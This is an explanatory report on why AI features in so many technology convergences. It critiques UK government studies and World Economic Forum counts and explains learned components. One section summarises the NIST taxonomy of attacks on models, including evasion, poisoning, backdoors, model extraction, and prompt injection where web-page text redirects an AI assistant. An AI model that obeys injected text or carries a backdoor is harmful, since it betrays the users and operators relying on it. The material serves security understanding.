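# Why AI dominates technology convergence, and the new classes of vulnerability it brings

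## What are technology convergence, a learned component and a vulnerability class?

Technology convergence is the tendency of technologies that began separately to become more closely integrated as they develop, and sometimes to merge. Computers and telecommunications converged to produce the internet. Automated vehicles depend on a later convergence of artificial intelligence (AI), connected devices and other technologies. Convergence also creates security risks. Once a standalone device is connected to a network, strangers can try to break into it from anywhere. When AI is one of the converging technologies, the combination also gains a part that learned its behaviour from data, which attackers can mislead in ways that do not work on ordinary software.

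### Convergence, pairings and emerging technologies

*Emerging technologies and their effect on cyber security* (Ash, Thomas and Anthi), a literature review published by the UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology in August 2025, defines terms for technology convergence. A pairing is two technologies that are likely to converge because each supports and extends the other, such as AI and the Internet of Things (IoT), the mass of everyday objects with a network connection. A grouping has more than two technologies. An application is a set of technologies that together do a particular job or meet a user's need, and it can become a technology that others build on, as the internet did.

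These authors call a technology emerging if its development or practical use still lies largely ahead. Most emerging technologies are new, though an old technology with a new use also qualifies. The authors aligned this definition with an earlier academic one that lists radical novelty, fast growth, coherence, prominent impact and uncertainty as the marks of an emerging technology. The category is loose in practice, since their shortlist includes cloud computing, 5G and AI, which were all in wide use when they wrote.

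A pairing can matter much more to one technology than to the other. Ash, Thomas and Anthi give the example of quantum communications (links that use quantum physics to protect messages) and low-orbit satellites. The satellites may be essential to the quantum links, but the links do little for most satellites. AI is often the less affected technology. Adding a model to a medical scanner may change the scanner a great deal and improve AI at that one task, but it leaves AI as a whole much the same. A high number of pairings for AI may therefore mean only that many products include AI.

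### Mirai and Stuxnet

Convergence caused security trouble well before AI was involved. In 2016, malicious software named Mirai took over cheap connected devices, including home routers, air-quality monitors and surveillance cameras, according to *Inside the infamous Mirai IoT Botnet*, a retrospective by the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare. Mirai scanned the internet for such devices and logged in with their makers' default passwords. *Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (Antonakakis, April and colleagues, 2017) tracked it over seven months and measured a peak of 600,000 infections. Mirai's operators used the devices for distributed denial-of-service attacks, in which many machines flood a target with more traffic than it can handle. One attack hit Dyn, a company that helps browsers find websites, and disrupted Twitter and Netflix. The UK later passed the Product Security and Telecommunications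 Infrastructure Act 2022 to raise the security of connected products.

Stuxnet, a self-spreading program from 2010, targeted Iranian nuclear facilities. It exploited a different convergence, between information technology (IT) and operational technology, the computers that monitor and control physical equipment. The designers of older plant controllers had not expected attacks from IT systems, so they had not built defences against them.

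The review for the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology distinguishes two possible effects of convergence. Convergence can change a technology's attack surface, meaning all the points at which an attacker can try to get in, or it can introduce a new class of vulnerability. Mirai and Stuxnet are examples of the first. A default password is the same mistake on a camera as on a server, but there were suddenly hundreds of thousands of cameras. AI can widen the attack surface too, but the argument that it also brings new classes of vulnerability rests on how its models come to behave as they do.

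### A learned component

A learned component is a part of a system that gets its behaviour from training on data. If a car's camera has to recognise stop signs, a programmer could instead write a rule by hand that reports a stop sign when the outline has eight sides and more than half of the face is red. Anyone who reads the rule can see that it will miss a sign half covered in snow, and can change it.

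The learned version starts from photographs that people have labelled "stop sign" or "other". These are the training data. Suppose, to keep the arithmetic small, that software reduces each photograph to two numbers between 0 and 1: its redness *r*, and how closely its outline matches an octagon, *o*. The model then calculates a score:

*s* = 3*r* + 2*o* − 2.5

If *s* is above zero, the camera reports a stop sign. The numbers 3, 2 and −2.5 are the model's parameters. A clean sign with *r* = 0.9 and *o* = 0.9 scores 2.0. A faded, partly hidden one with *r* = 0.4 and *o* = 0.6 scores −0.1, so the camera misses it.

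A training algorithm, not a programmer, sets these parameters. It starts from arbitrary values, then repeatedly scores the labelled photographs, measures the errors with a formula called a loss function, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the loss. The faded sign is labelled "stop sign", so its negative score counts as an error. Raising the second parameter from 2 to 2.5 lifts its score to 0.2 and corrects the error, but it also changes the score of every other picture. The score of a reddish shop sign with *r* = 0.3 and *o* = 0.7 rises from −0.2 to 0.15, so the camera now misclassifies it as a stop sign.

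The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the answer flips. Here it is the points where *s* equals zero, which form a straight line on a graph of *r* against *o*. A real sign classifier works on pixels. Even a small colour image of 32 by 32 pixels is 3,072 numbers, and the model may pass them through many layers of calculation with millions of parameters. It produces one score for each kind of sign and reports the highest. Its decision boundaries are surfaces in a space of 3,072 dimensions, which nobody can draw or check by eye. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), notes that most models that make predictions learn only such a boundary. They hold no separate description of what a stop sign is.

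Before installing the model, its developers usually test it on photographs that they kept out of training. Once installed, the model performs inference, which means it calculates scores for new images using its existing parameters. If the camera misreads a sign, an engineer can't trace the error to a faulty line of code, because a very large number of parameters contributed to the score. Engineers usually correct such errors by training the model again with more data, which can have side effects like the one on the shop sign.

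A learned component rarely works alone. The sign camera also has driver software, a network connection and conventional code that decides when to brake. Attackers can target those parts with ordinary methods, which Vassilev and colleagues leave to conventional security taxonomies. They cover adversarial machine learning, the study of attacks that exploit the statistical, data-based nature of the model.

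### Vulnerabilities, classes and controls

NIST's *vulnerability* entry, in the institute's online glossary, collects more than a dozen definitions. The commonest describes a weakness in a system, its security procedures, its internal controls or its implementation that a threat source could exploit or trigger. A narrower one ties the term to three goals that security engineers have long used:

- Confidentiality means that only authorised people can read something, such as the photographs used to train the sign model.
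- Integrity means that data and results are correct and that nobody has tampered with them. A camera that reports a speed limit where there is a stop sign has lost it.
- Availability means that the system answers when somebody needs it. A correct reading that arrives after the junction is of no use.

A vulnerability class is a kind of weakness that many systems share. MITRE, a US non-profit organisation that maintains a public catalogue of weaknesses, uses "weakness" for a condition that can occur in many products and "vulnerability" for a specific instance in one product. For example, the default password on one model of camera is a vulnerability that belongs to the class of default passwords. The distinction matters because a manufacturer can fix its own camera while other products with default passwords remain vulnerable.

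The catalogue already has an entry for the weakness in the sign camera. MITRE's *Inadequate Detection or Handling of Adversarial Input Perturbations in Automated Recognition Mechanism* covers products that use machine learning or a similar mechanism to recognise images, sound or other complex inputs, but don't properly handle inputs altered to produce the wrong answer. Modified road signs are one of its examples. It lists possible damage to integrity, availability and confidentiality. MITRE added the entry in March 2018 and last updated it in April 2026. Catalogues divide conventional flaws much more finely, but this entry still has no narrower entries beneath it. MITRE suggests that the absence of narrower entries may reflect a lack of research in the software security community on classifying such weaknesses.

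A control is a measure that prevents, detects or limits the exploitation of a vulnerability. Standard security controls are the usual ones for IT systems: access control, input validation (checking that incoming data have the expected form), encryption, patching, malware and intrusion detection, logging, and penetration testing, in which hired specialists try to break in. The review for the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology gives firewalls, intrusion detection, audits and patching as examples of traditional IT controls. Against Mirai, the relevant controls are changing the password and blocking unwanted connections.

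### How NIST sorts attacks on models

Vassilev and colleagues from NIST, Northeastern University, Cisco, and the US and UK government AI institutes wrote the current edition of the NIST taxonomy, published in March 2025. It separates predictive AI, such as the sign classifier, from generative AI, which produces text, images or other content. Much of today's generative AI is built on foundation models, which are large models that a developer trains once on broad data and others adapt for many products.

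The taxonomy sorts attacks first by stage. During training, an attacker may control some of the data, their labels, the model's parameters or the training code. During deployment, when inference takes place, the attacker uses the trained model's inputs or outputs.

The taxonomy also classifies attacks by the attacker's goal. The first two goals, breaking availability and violating integrity, are familiar. The third is called "privacy" rather than the conventional "confidentiality" because a model can leak in an unusual way. Even if a company encrypts its training data and lets nobody read them, an outsider may still work out some of their contents from the finished model's answers. "Privacy" also covers theft of the model's parameters or design. Generative AI adds a fourth goal, misuse, which means getting round the restrictions that a developer has placed on a model's output. Older documents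 may call this "abuse", a name that NIST dropped in the 2025 edition, as SC Media's *NIST releases new AI attack taxonomy with expanded GenAI section* reported.

The table places the main attacks by stage and goal, with an illustration of each.

| Attack | Stage | Goal | Illustration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Inference | Integrity | Stickers on a stop sign make the camera report a speed limit |
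| Data poisoning | Training | Integrity or availability | Planted photographs with wrong labels make the model unreliable |
| Backdoor | Training, then inference | Integrity | The camera misreads only those signs that carry a chosen mark |
| Energy-latency attack | Inference | Availability | Crafted images slow the model until its answers come too late |
| Membership inference | Inference | Privacy | An outsider learns whether a certain photograph was in the training data |
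| Model extraction | Inference | Privacy | A competitor copies the model by sending it many queries |
| Prompt injection | Inference | Any of the four | Text on a web page redirects an AI assistant that reads it |

Attacks also differ in how much the attacker knows. A white-box attacker knows everything about the system, including the training data, the model's design and any defences. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the system and can only send inputs and look at the outputs. A gray-box attacker has partial knowledge, such as the model's design but not its parameters. Vassilev and colleagues call black-box attacks the most practical, because they need only the access that any user has. Researchers study white-box attacks mainly to find out how a system holds up in the worst case, so a high success rate in a white-box experiment doesn't predict how often criminals will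 succeed. A black-box attacker who extracts a good copy of the model can then plan further attacks with much of a white-box attacker's knowledge.

### The claim about AI

Ash, Thomas and Anthi conclude in their review for the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology that AI is likely to have an "outsized impact" on convergence among emerging technologies. They add that it brings "new classes of vulnerabilities" to the technologies it converges with, and that these are "often not considered as part of standard security controls". The government published the review on the department's *Emerging technology pairings and their effects on cyber security* (2025) page, with a notice that the department commissioned it as independent research and that its views do not represent government policy.

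The part about impact is a forecast, and its source cautions that funding and interest shape what researchers publish and may have left AI overrepresented in the literature searched.

Whether the claim about vulnerabilities holds depends on what "new" means. The paper's main example is the adversarial attack, which makes a model produce a wrong output. Security researchers have long known about attacks on learned components. Vassilev and colleagues date the first poisoning attacks to 2006, against software that generated signatures for detecting computer worms, and MITRE's entry on altered inputs is eight years old. Such weaknesses can still be new to a manufacturer of cars or insulin pumps that has never shipped a trained model, and this is the more defensible reading of the claim. No measured rate supports the word "often" in the claim, because Ash, Thomas and Anthi reviewed literature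 and did not survey the controls that organisations run.

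## Does AI take part in more convergences than other technologies?

AI ranks first by a large margin in three recent lists of technology combinations, which come from a UK literature review, interviews with security experts, and a World Economic Forum catalogue of commercial combinations. But the lists share some sources, and they mostly record how often people mention AI alongside another technology. Two technologies can often be mentioned together without depending much on each other.

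### How the UK review counted

Ash, Thomas and Anthi began their review for the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology with a long list of technologies, taken mainly from three publications: the agency Innovate UK's list of 50 emerging technologies, NATO's science and technology trends for 2023 to 2043, and the consultancy McKinsey's 2024 outlook. To shorten the list, they asked whether each technology would be in wide use within five years and how much it could disrupt cyber security. They also checked whether it belonged to one of the government's priority areas (AI, engineering biology, future telecommunications, semiconductors and quantum technologies).

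The 46 shortlisted technologies form 1,035 possible pairs, too many to assess by hand, so the authors automated a first pass. For each pair, a script searched Google Scholar for both names plus the word "cyber" in publications from 2021 to 2024, and recorded the number of results. The authors then added up the results for each technology and rescaled the totals to run from 0 to 1, which gave each technology an "influence score". A few technologies, AI in particular, scored much higher than the rest.

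The review covers 11 pairs, each matching one of the 20 highest-scoring technologies with another from anywhere on the shortlist, with a preference for pairs that had produced many results. Taking only the top-scoring pairs would have made the review narrow.

They then searched four academic repositories for papers on each pair, keeping only those that were in English, dated from after November 2021, and dealt mainly with the convergence and its effects on cyber security. They also followed up the references in the papers they found, so one pair ended up with more papers than the initial search had produced.

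In the results, a digital twin is a virtual copy of a real object or process, updated with live data. Edge computing processes data on or near the device that collects it. A blockchain is a shared record that is very hard to alter after the fact. Quantum sensors use quantum effects to measure tiny changes in quantities such as gravity.

| Pair | Papers in initial search | Papers kept |
|---|---|---|
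| Digital twins and AI | 2,083 | 27 |
| Blockchain and AI | 75 | 19 |
| AI and IoT | 264 | 18 |
| AI and personalised medicine | 241 | 18 |
| Quantum communications and IoT | 250 | 18 |
| Low-orbit satellites and quantum communications | 28 | 11 |
| Edge computing and IoT | 112 | 8 |
| Brain–computer interfaces and robotics | 268 | 7 |
| Biological computing and IoT | 2 | 5 |
| AI and quantum sensing | 42 | 1 |
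| Swarm technology and neurotechnology | 0 | 0 |

AI is in five of the 11 pairs and 83 (63%) of the 132 papers kept. IoT comes next, with four pairs and 49 papers. The 18 papers on AI and IoT count towards both totals.

### Problems with the count

If someone drew 11 pairs at random from the 1,035, any one technology would appear in about 0.5 pairs on average. AI appears in five, about ten times as many. But the authors picked the pairs themselves, so this count reflects their judgement about what to study. They were also trying to limit the dominance of AI, whose share would probably have been higher if they had taken the pairs with the most Google Scholar results.

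The paper count depends on the same choice. Without the pair of digital twins and AI, for instance, AI would still lead, but its share would fall by ten percentage points to 53% (56 of the remaining 105 papers).

A more serious problem is how the authors divided up the technologies. They searched for all AI-related technologies as "Artificial Intelligence" so that differences in naming would not distort the ranking. This is reasonable, since a paper on neural networks is about AI whatever its title. But the shortlist has separate entries for 5G, private 5G networks, 6G, Wi-Fi 7, millimetre wave, terahertz radio and low-power wide-area networks. If these seven were combined as "wireless communication", they might score close to AI. The authors did group some other technologies for the search, but AI is the only group they name, so it's hard to tell how much the grouping affected the ranking.

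The shortlist is also uneven because it includes nuclear fusion, room-temperature superconductors and space-based solar power, which seem unlikely to meet its test of wide use within five years. There is probably little security research that pairs these with other technologies, and each such entry makes the remaining technologies look better connected.

The search word "cyber" also matches papers that have nothing to do with security. Engineers use "cyber-physical system" for machinery under computer control, which is what many digital twins represent. When Ash, Thomas and Anthi read the papers on digital twins and AI, they threw out a large share for this reason. The Google Scholar search used the same word, so it presumably picked up the same irrelevant papers and raised AI's influence score.

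The first pass gave misleading results for two of the chosen pairs. Swarm technology and neurotechnology had looked like a widely discussed pair, but the authors found no relevant papers and attributed the earlier results to false positives. For AI and quantum sensing, they were left with only one paper, which did not discuss security.

Adding up results also hides where they come from. Of the 2,705 papers returned by the initial repository searches for AI's five pairs, 2,083 were about digital twins. A technology with one heavily studied pairing can therefore have a higher total than a technology with many less-studied ones. The review illustrates AI's influence with a diagram of connected technologies, but it leaves out every technology that has no link to AI, so readers can see that AI has many links but can't compare it with IoT or any other technology.

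Some errors in the count understate AI's role. Brain–computer interfaces, which turn signals from the brain or muscles into commands, are counted as a pair with robotics rather than AI, but they rely on machine learning to work out what the user wants. The paper also lists AI as a third member of the combination of biological computing and IoT. If such cases are included, at least seven of the 11 pairs involve AI. The presence of a trained model also matters for security, however the pair is labelled.

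### Frequent pairs and close pairs

AI has a huge literature, so it will appear alongside almost any other technology fairly often by coincidence. To allow for this, an analyst can compare the number of papers that mention both technologies with the number to expect if the two had nothing to do with each other:

expected papers on both = (papers on A × papers on B) ÷ all papers

In a hypothetical collection of 10,000 papers, 4,000 mention AI, 2,000 mention IoT, 200 mention low-orbit satellites and 100 mention quantum communications. Since 40% of all the papers mention AI, about 40 of the 100 papers on quantum communications should mention it too, even if the two technologies have no special connection. Dividing the observed number of papers that mention both by this expected number gives a ratio. A ratio above 1 means the two technologies appear together more often than chance would suggest.

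| Invented pair | Observed papers | Expected papers | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI and IoT | 1,000 | 800 | 1.25 |
| AI and quantum communications | 30 | 40 | 0.75 |
| Quantum communications and satellites | 20 | 2 | 10 |

Both AI pairs have more joint papers than the pair of quantum communications and satellites, but lower ratios of actual joint papers to the number expected by chance. Quantum communications and satellites appear together ten times as often as expected, while AI and quantum communications appear together less often than expected.

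Something similar may be true of the real pairs. The UK review's initial search found only 28 papers on satellites and quantum communications, against 241 on AI and personalised medicine. Yet the review describes satellites as likely to be a key enabling technology for quantum communications. Calculating the ratio for real pairs would also require the number of papers on each technology separately. The influence score does not adjust for those numbers.

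The ratio is unreliable when the numbers are small. If one technology appears in five of the 10,000 papers and another in ten, the expected overlap is 0.005 papers, so a single paper that mentions both gives a ratio of 200. Many emerging technologies appear in few papers, so anyone using the ratio on them would have to set a minimum number of papers or test whether the result could be due to chance.

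The ratio is better for finding out which technologies need each other. Raw frequency is more useful for product security, because a weakness in trained models affects every device that contains such a model, whether or not the combination is surprising. Testing the claim that AI takes part in *more convergences* than other technologies requires a third measure, the number of different technologies that appear with AI more often than chance would predict. The influence score doesn't measure that either.

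### The pairs that experts named

The department published a second study, *Securing converged technologies* (Dwyer and Brough, 2025), on the same day as the literature review. Dwyer and Brough interviewed 16 experts for about an hour each in January and February 2025, and held a three-hour workshop with four more. They asked, among other things, which convergences would matter most for cyber security.

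The experts came up with nine pairs. Five combine AI with another technology: quantum technologies, next-generation networks, biotechnology, operational technology or weapons. The other four are big data with blockchain, biotechnology with military processes, novel materials with hardware, and quantum technologies with facial recognition. The last of these arguably includes AI too, since facial recognition now normally relies on a trained model, which would make six. Apart from AI, only quantum technologies and biotechnology are in more than one pair, with two each. The experts raised AI with quantum technologies most often.

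All but one of the 20 participants came from the research team's own network, and most worked in or near cyber security. Dwyer and Brough warn against generalising from the participants' answers. For comparing technologies, though, the source of the answers matters more than the sample size. The experts found it hard to think of convergences unprompted and kept referring to official strategy documents. All 20 types of technology they named fitted NATO's list of disruptive technologies or the EU's list of critical ones, and AI is on both. AI's prominence in the interviews may therefore partly reflect what NATO and the EU had already decided to emphasise. The literature review had also started from a NATO document.

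One participant doubted whether some of these combinations are convergences, and imagined a phone with a quantum random number generator and AI software that scans for attacks. Both would be in one device, but, the participant said, "they're still isolated from each other". Counting papers or listing pairs cannot distinguish this case from one in which the technologies change each other.

### The World Economic Forum's 23 patterns

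The World Economic Forum's *Technology Convergence Report* (2025), written with the consultancy Capgemini, is about business opportunities, not security. It divides technology into eight domains, among them AI, robotics and quantum technologies. According to the World Economic Forum, the report breaks these down into 238 subcomponents, matches them with one another and filters the results to 23 "combination patterns", such as intelligent power grids and swarm robotics. Each pattern has a diagram showing which domains it draws on.

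AI appears in 18 of the 20 patterns that belong to domains other than quantum technologies. The table shows how often each domain appears. The last column excludes each domain's own patterns, since it is bound to appear in those.

| Domain | Patterns that include it, out of 20 | Other domains' patterns that include it |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 18 | 15 of 17 |
| Omni compute (computing spread across networks and devices) | 10 | 8 of 18 |
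| Advanced materials | 8 | 5 of 17 |
| Spatial intelligence (mapping and interpreting physical space) | 7 | 4 of 17 |
| Engineering biology | 6 | 3 of 17 |
| Robotics | 5 | 2 of 17 |
| Next-generation energy | 4 | 1 of 17 |

If the seven domains had equal shares, each would be in about eight patterns. AI would still lead omni compute by 18 to 13 even if all three quantum patterns included omni compute and none included AI. The table is better evidence of AI's breadth than the UK review, because it shows AI combining with every other domain it lists.

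However, the definition of the AI domain is broad. The pattern for bio-engineered materials counts as an AI combination, but the only parts of its diagram that could plausibly be AI are "material design optimization" and "biological process modelling", and engineers can do both with conventional simulation. Conversely, cell-cultivation systems are one of the two patterns counted as having no AI, although the accompanying text mentions culture conditions optimised by AI.

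The filter applied to the patterns also favoured AI. It kept only combinations already in use across several industries. A combination confined to one industry would be excluded, however tightly its parts depended on each other, while a technology that most industries already use was more likely to appear in the combinations that remained. The World Economic Forum's summary calls AI "the connective tissue of convergence", a description based on a selection that favoured widely used technologies.

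A second edition, the World Economic Forum's *Technology Convergence* (2026), follows five combinations as companies try to bring them into wide use. All five include AI. Cognitive robots, digital twins and intelligent grids come from the 2025 list. The fourth combination is the autonomous laboratory, and the World Economic Forum's press release *Technology Convergence Is Redefining Competitive Advantage* (2026) describes Chinese examples that link robotics, AI and data platforms. The fifth is the non-invasive brain–computer interface, which needs machine learning to decode its signals. These are case studies selected for the report, so they add examples to the 2025 count but don't test it.

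### Semiconductors, digital communication and patents

Semiconductors would rank ahead of AI in a count of which technologies depend on which, because every AI model runs on chips, whereas many chips are used only for other things. They hardly figure in the UK review, even though they are one of the government's five priority areas. The shortlist includes photonic and neuromorphic computing, which involve new kinds of chip, but not semiconductors as such. Ordinary chips are too well established to count as emerging, so the review did not compare AI with them.

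The same pattern holds over a longer period. The World Economic Forum's 2026 edition charts the technologies that came together in four generations of computing, from early mainframes in the 1950s to the cloud. Semiconductor materials and communication networks contribute to all four. AI contributes to three, and only because the edition counts methods such as "rules-based optimization" as AI, which involves no training on data.

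AI's clear lead in pairs depends on how the UK review categorises technologies. The review lists IoT, quantum communications and low-orbit satellites separately, but all three are largely about moving data from one place to another. If they were counted as one technology, digital communication, they would be in five of the 11 pairs, the same number as AI, and would have 60 of the 132 papers, against AI's 83. This grouping is open to dispute, since IoT also involves sensors and processing, but so is putting every kind of AI under one name.

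Patent counts also depend on how AI is defined, even though patent offices sort inventions into detailed technical classes. *Exploring Artificial Intelligence as a General Purpose Technology with Patent Data* (Hötte et al., 2022) found that between 3% and 17% of US patents count as AI, depending on the method used to identify them. Any count of the technologies that appear alongside AI will therefore vary a great deal too.

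On this evidence, AI probably combines with a wider range of technologies than any other *emerging* technology does. The Forum's patterns are the strongest support, because AI's lead there is too wide for a few doubtful classifications to explain. The agreement between the sources is weaker evidence than it appears, because both UK studies relied on lists that governments and military planners had already drawn up. None of the sources gives a reliable figure for AI's lead or shows that AI's combinations are more closely integrated than those of other technologies. Semiconductors and communication networks are probably at least as widespread, but they have been part of ordinary products for decades, so the people who secure those products have had time to get used to them.

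## Why does AI combine with so many other technologies?

AI combines with many technologies because most of them produce data, and a trained model can turn that data into predictions people will pay for. Adding a model to a product has also become cheaper, and competition and government policy have pushed companies to do it. Researchers disagree about how much each cause matters, and nobody has measured their relative contributions. Separating the causes is useful because only some of them result in a learned component inside the finished product.

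### General-purpose technology

Many economists describe AI as a general-purpose technology, like the electric motor or the microprocessor. Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg set out the theory behind the term in 1995. Cockburn, Henderson and Stern (2019), in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Innovation*, list the usual criteria for such a technology:

- It has uses in many sectors.
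- It prompts further inventions in the sectors that use it.
- It keeps improving rapidly.

The second and third features reinforce each other. More accurate image recognition gives a carmaker a reason to develop automatic braking. The carmaker's purchases then give AI developers money and a motive to improve recognition further, perhaps enough for use in medical scanners. Each round can combine AI with another technology. But the carmaker earns nothing from the benefit to scanner makers, so it invests less than would be best for everyone, and the cycle can stall.

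Good evidence shows that the core technology keeps improving. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2026), in *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI*, compare a $349 graphics processor from 2007, which could do 0.3 trillion calculations a second, with a $299 one from 2024 that could do 15.1 trillion. The price of a trillion calculations a second fell from about $1,160 to $20. They also find many follow-on inventions, such as software kits that connect models to robots.

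The evidence for wide use is harder to interpret. Baily and colleagues report a Census Bureau estimate that about 17% of US firms used AI in March 2026, while the consultancy McKinsey put the share at 88% in November 2025. The Census Bureau surveys a representative sample, which consists mostly of small firms, whereas McKinsey's respondents came largely from big corporations. The wording of the question also affects the result. *From the firm- to the application-level* (Castellacci, 2026) cites research in which 7% of US firms used AI to produce goods or services, but 17% used it in some business function.

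Bresnahan himself has doubted that AI is a general-purpose technology (GPT) yet. In *What innovation paths for AI to become a GPT?* (2024), he argued that the early commercial uses were extremely profitable but narrow, and that AI would need further inventions to spread across commercial sectors. The early uses succeeded where firms did not first have to go through a digital transformation, which means rebuilding their operations around software and data. All the routes he saw to wider use require that transformation.

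In the Technology Policy Institute's *The Economic Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the transcript of an August 2024 panel, one speaker estimated that a couple of dozen companies, including Meta and Alphabet, had stunning AI applications. He said that about 6% of American companies had an AI application their management had heard of, and that in the rest somebody was experimenting with a language model. By contrast, Zeytoon-Nejad's *AI and the Economy* (2026) already classes AI with steam and electricity.

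The obstacle Bresnahan means is co-invention, the work users must do to adapt a general capability to their own needs. Castellacci explains that suppliers can't easily do this work for their customers, because it depends on knowledge of each customer's processes and data. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2024), in *Similarities and Differences in the Adoption of General Purpose Technologies*, argue that adoption depends on the distinct benefit a technology offers as well as the cost of co-invention. Steam offered a new source of power, and the internet offered communication. Today's AI mainly offers prediction in a broad sense, which includes estimating what a picture shows or which word comes next, and nearly every sector has some use for that.

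Bresnahan's doubts matter more for economic growth than for convergence. Growth depends on many firms using AI heavily, but two technologies can count as a pairing as soon as a few companies build products that combine them. AI could therefore have more pairings than any other emerging technology and still not be general-purpose in Bresnahan's sense.

### A method of invention

In 1957 the economist Zvi Griliches described hybrid corn as the invention of a method of inventing. Breeders who knew how to cross inbred lines could produce a different variety for each locality and apply the method to other crops. Cockburn and colleagues think that deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, may also be a method of inventing. They compare it to the optical lens, which had a direct use in spectacles but changed science through the microscope and telescope.

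Few technologies are both a method of invention and general-purpose. Cockburn and colleagues sort their examples like this:

| | Narrow use | General-purpose |
|---|---|---|
| **Not a method of invention** | Industrial robots | Robots that sense and react, such as autonomous vehicles |
| **Method of invention** | Fixed algorithms, such as those for analysing brain scans | Deep learning |

Cockburn and colleagues' main example is Atomwise, a start-up that trained neural networks to predict which molecules would have a biological effect. Atomwise started with drugs and then moved to pesticides, so one research method paired AI with two fields. When they wrote, no drug found this way had reached the market. Cockburn and colleagues also examined papers and patents from 1990 to 2015 and found that research on learning systems shifted quickly towards applications, especially after 2009. They called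 this evidence preliminary.

Later indicators point the same way. Baily and colleagues report that an index of AI-related US patents began to climb in 2018 and has stayed about 50% higher since 2019. From 2023, about 60 public companies a quarter mentioned AI near a word such as "research" or "discover". These measures track activity, but they don't show that researchers who use AI invent more. Baily and colleagues also describe an unresolved debate about whether generative models learn the underlying structure of what they model or only a large collection of rules of thumb. A model with only rules of thumb could still screen molecules, but it would be little help in finding a new scientific law.

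This explanation matters for security because a product designed with AI doesn't necessarily contain AI. If a metallurgist uses a model to design an alloy, the alloy contains no model, so an attacker could sabotage the research but could not manipulate the finished metal with misleading inputs. A count of pairings that includes AI with new materials or drug discovery therefore overstates the number of products that contain a learned component.

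### One design for many kinds of data

Engineers once needed different software for language, pictures and robot control. They can now use much the same model design for all three if they first turn the data into a sequence of tokens, small pieces that a model processes as units. The examples in the table use round numbers.

| Data | One token | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Text | A word or part of a word | "Stop sign ahead" becomes 3 tokens |
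| Image | A small square of pixels | A 32 by 32 image, cut into 4 by 4 squares, becomes 64 tokens |
| Protein | One amino acid, usually from 20 standard kinds | A chain of 300 amino acids becomes 300 tokens |
| Robot movement | The rotation of one joint, rounded to one of 256 steps | A command to 6 joints becomes 6 tokens |

Each square in the image has 16 pixels with three colour values each, so it holds 48 numbers. The 64 squares together contain the same 3,072 numbers as the original picture. For the robot, rounding loses some detail. If a joint can turn through 180 degrees, each of the 256 steps covers about 0.7 degrees, which may be too coarse for delicate work.

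The usual design for processing tokens is the transformer, which researchers at Google introduced in 2017. It first converts each token into an embedding, a list of numbers whose values come from training, and adds information about the token's position. Next comes a calculation called attention, which adjusts each token's numbers in the light of the others. Baily and colleagues explain that the transformer derives three further lists from each embedding, called the query, the key and the value. It multiplies the query of token *i* with the key of token *j*, number by number, and adds up the results to get a score, *s*ᵢⱼ. It then turns the scores into weights that add up to 1:

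weight of token *j* for token *i* = exp(*s*ᵢⱼ) ÷ sum of exp(*s*ᵢₖ) over all tokens *k*

Suppose that in a text about a faded sign, the word "it" scores 2 against "sign" and 0 against "road", and ignore all other words. Since exp(2) is about 7.4 and exp(0) is 1, "sign" gets a weight of 0.88 and "road" 0.12. (Real transformers scale the scores down first.) The new numbers for "it" are the weighted average of the two words' values, so they mostly reflect the sign. A small neural network then processes each token separately, and the procedure repeats. One version of Meta's Llama 3 runs it 32 times.

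This arithmetic is the same whether a token began as a word, a patch of sky or an amino acid, so a more efficient way of calculating attention for text may also help people who work on proteins. Developers can also combine different kinds of data in one model. Baily and colleagues describe models that take in text, images and sensor readings and output instructions for a robot, such as how far to rotate a joint and with how much force.

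The transformer made it easier to carry a method from one field to another, but earlier neural networks could also work on almost anything that engineers could express as numbers. The transformer came too late to have started the trend, since Cockburn and colleagues date the turn towards applications to the years after 2009. Somebody also still has to collect data for each field, because a model trained only on English text is no use for protein folding. And AI still consists of several techniques, including reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good decisions. Li, in *This month in AI*, describes power grids that combine reinforcement learning with new batteries.

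### More data than people can read

A single high-definition camera that records 30 frames a second produces about 16 terabytes a day before compression. A site with 200 such cameras would generate 4,800 hours of video every day, and 600 people would have to work eight-hour shifts to watch it all. Most of the video goes unwatched unless software analyzes it. The same is true of satellite images, factory sensor readings and much of the data that digital twins receive.

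Network security has this problem too. One expert interviewed by Dwyer and Brough expected converged technologies to make security logs overflow, and saw AI as a way to have many more "artificial eyes" on a network. Developers also use recordings from industrial robots and autonomous vehicles to train better models, according to Baily and colleagues. More devices therefore increase both the demand for AI and the supply of training data.

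Automated analysis needs AI mainly when the pattern in the data is too complicated for anybody to write down, such as the appearance of a pedestrian half hidden behind a parked van. A freezer alarm needs only a rule that compares the temperature with a limit, however many freezers there are.

Data can also stop AI from spreading. The economist Carol Corrado pointed out on the Technology Policy Institute's panel that a firm can copy a competitor's technology almost for free but not its proprietary data, so each firm has to collect its own at considerable expense. Cockburn and colleagues worried that companies would race to hoard data in fields such as autonomous driving, which would slow progress for everyone else. The supply of data may explain why AI pairs with sensors and connected devices, but not how quickly a use spreads between firms.

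### The low cost of reuse

Developers spend heavily to train a large model, but they can copy it for almost nothing. Zeytoon-Nejad notes that one trained model can often serve millions of users at little extra cost. Every answer uses computing power, which sets AI apart from most digital goods, but reusing a model is still far cheaper than training a new one for every product.

A manufacturer can reuse a foundation model by fine-tuning it, which means training it a little further on examples from the manufacturer's own field. It can also leave the model on the developer's computers and have its product send inputs and receive answers through a programming interface. More recently, developers have adopted tool protocols, which are common formats for connecting models to databases and other software. The AI company Anthropic published one of these, the Model Context Protocol, in 2024. Connecting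 each of 10 models to each of 50 tools would take 500 separate connectors without a common format. A common format reduces that to 60 adapters, one for each model and each tool.

Castellacci describes a case in which the buyer trained no model. In 2025 the consultancy KPMG took an AI assistant that SAP sells with its business software and gave it KPMG's own records of moving clients from one software system to another. Coding errors reportedly fell by half, and consultants said they saved about ninety minutes a day. KPMG's competitors can buy the same assistant. Even with cheap models available, KPMG still had to do the work of co-invention, which here meant choosing which of about three million documents were worth giving the assistant. The example comes from a World Economic Forum publication about companies' AI projects, and such publications tend to feature successes.

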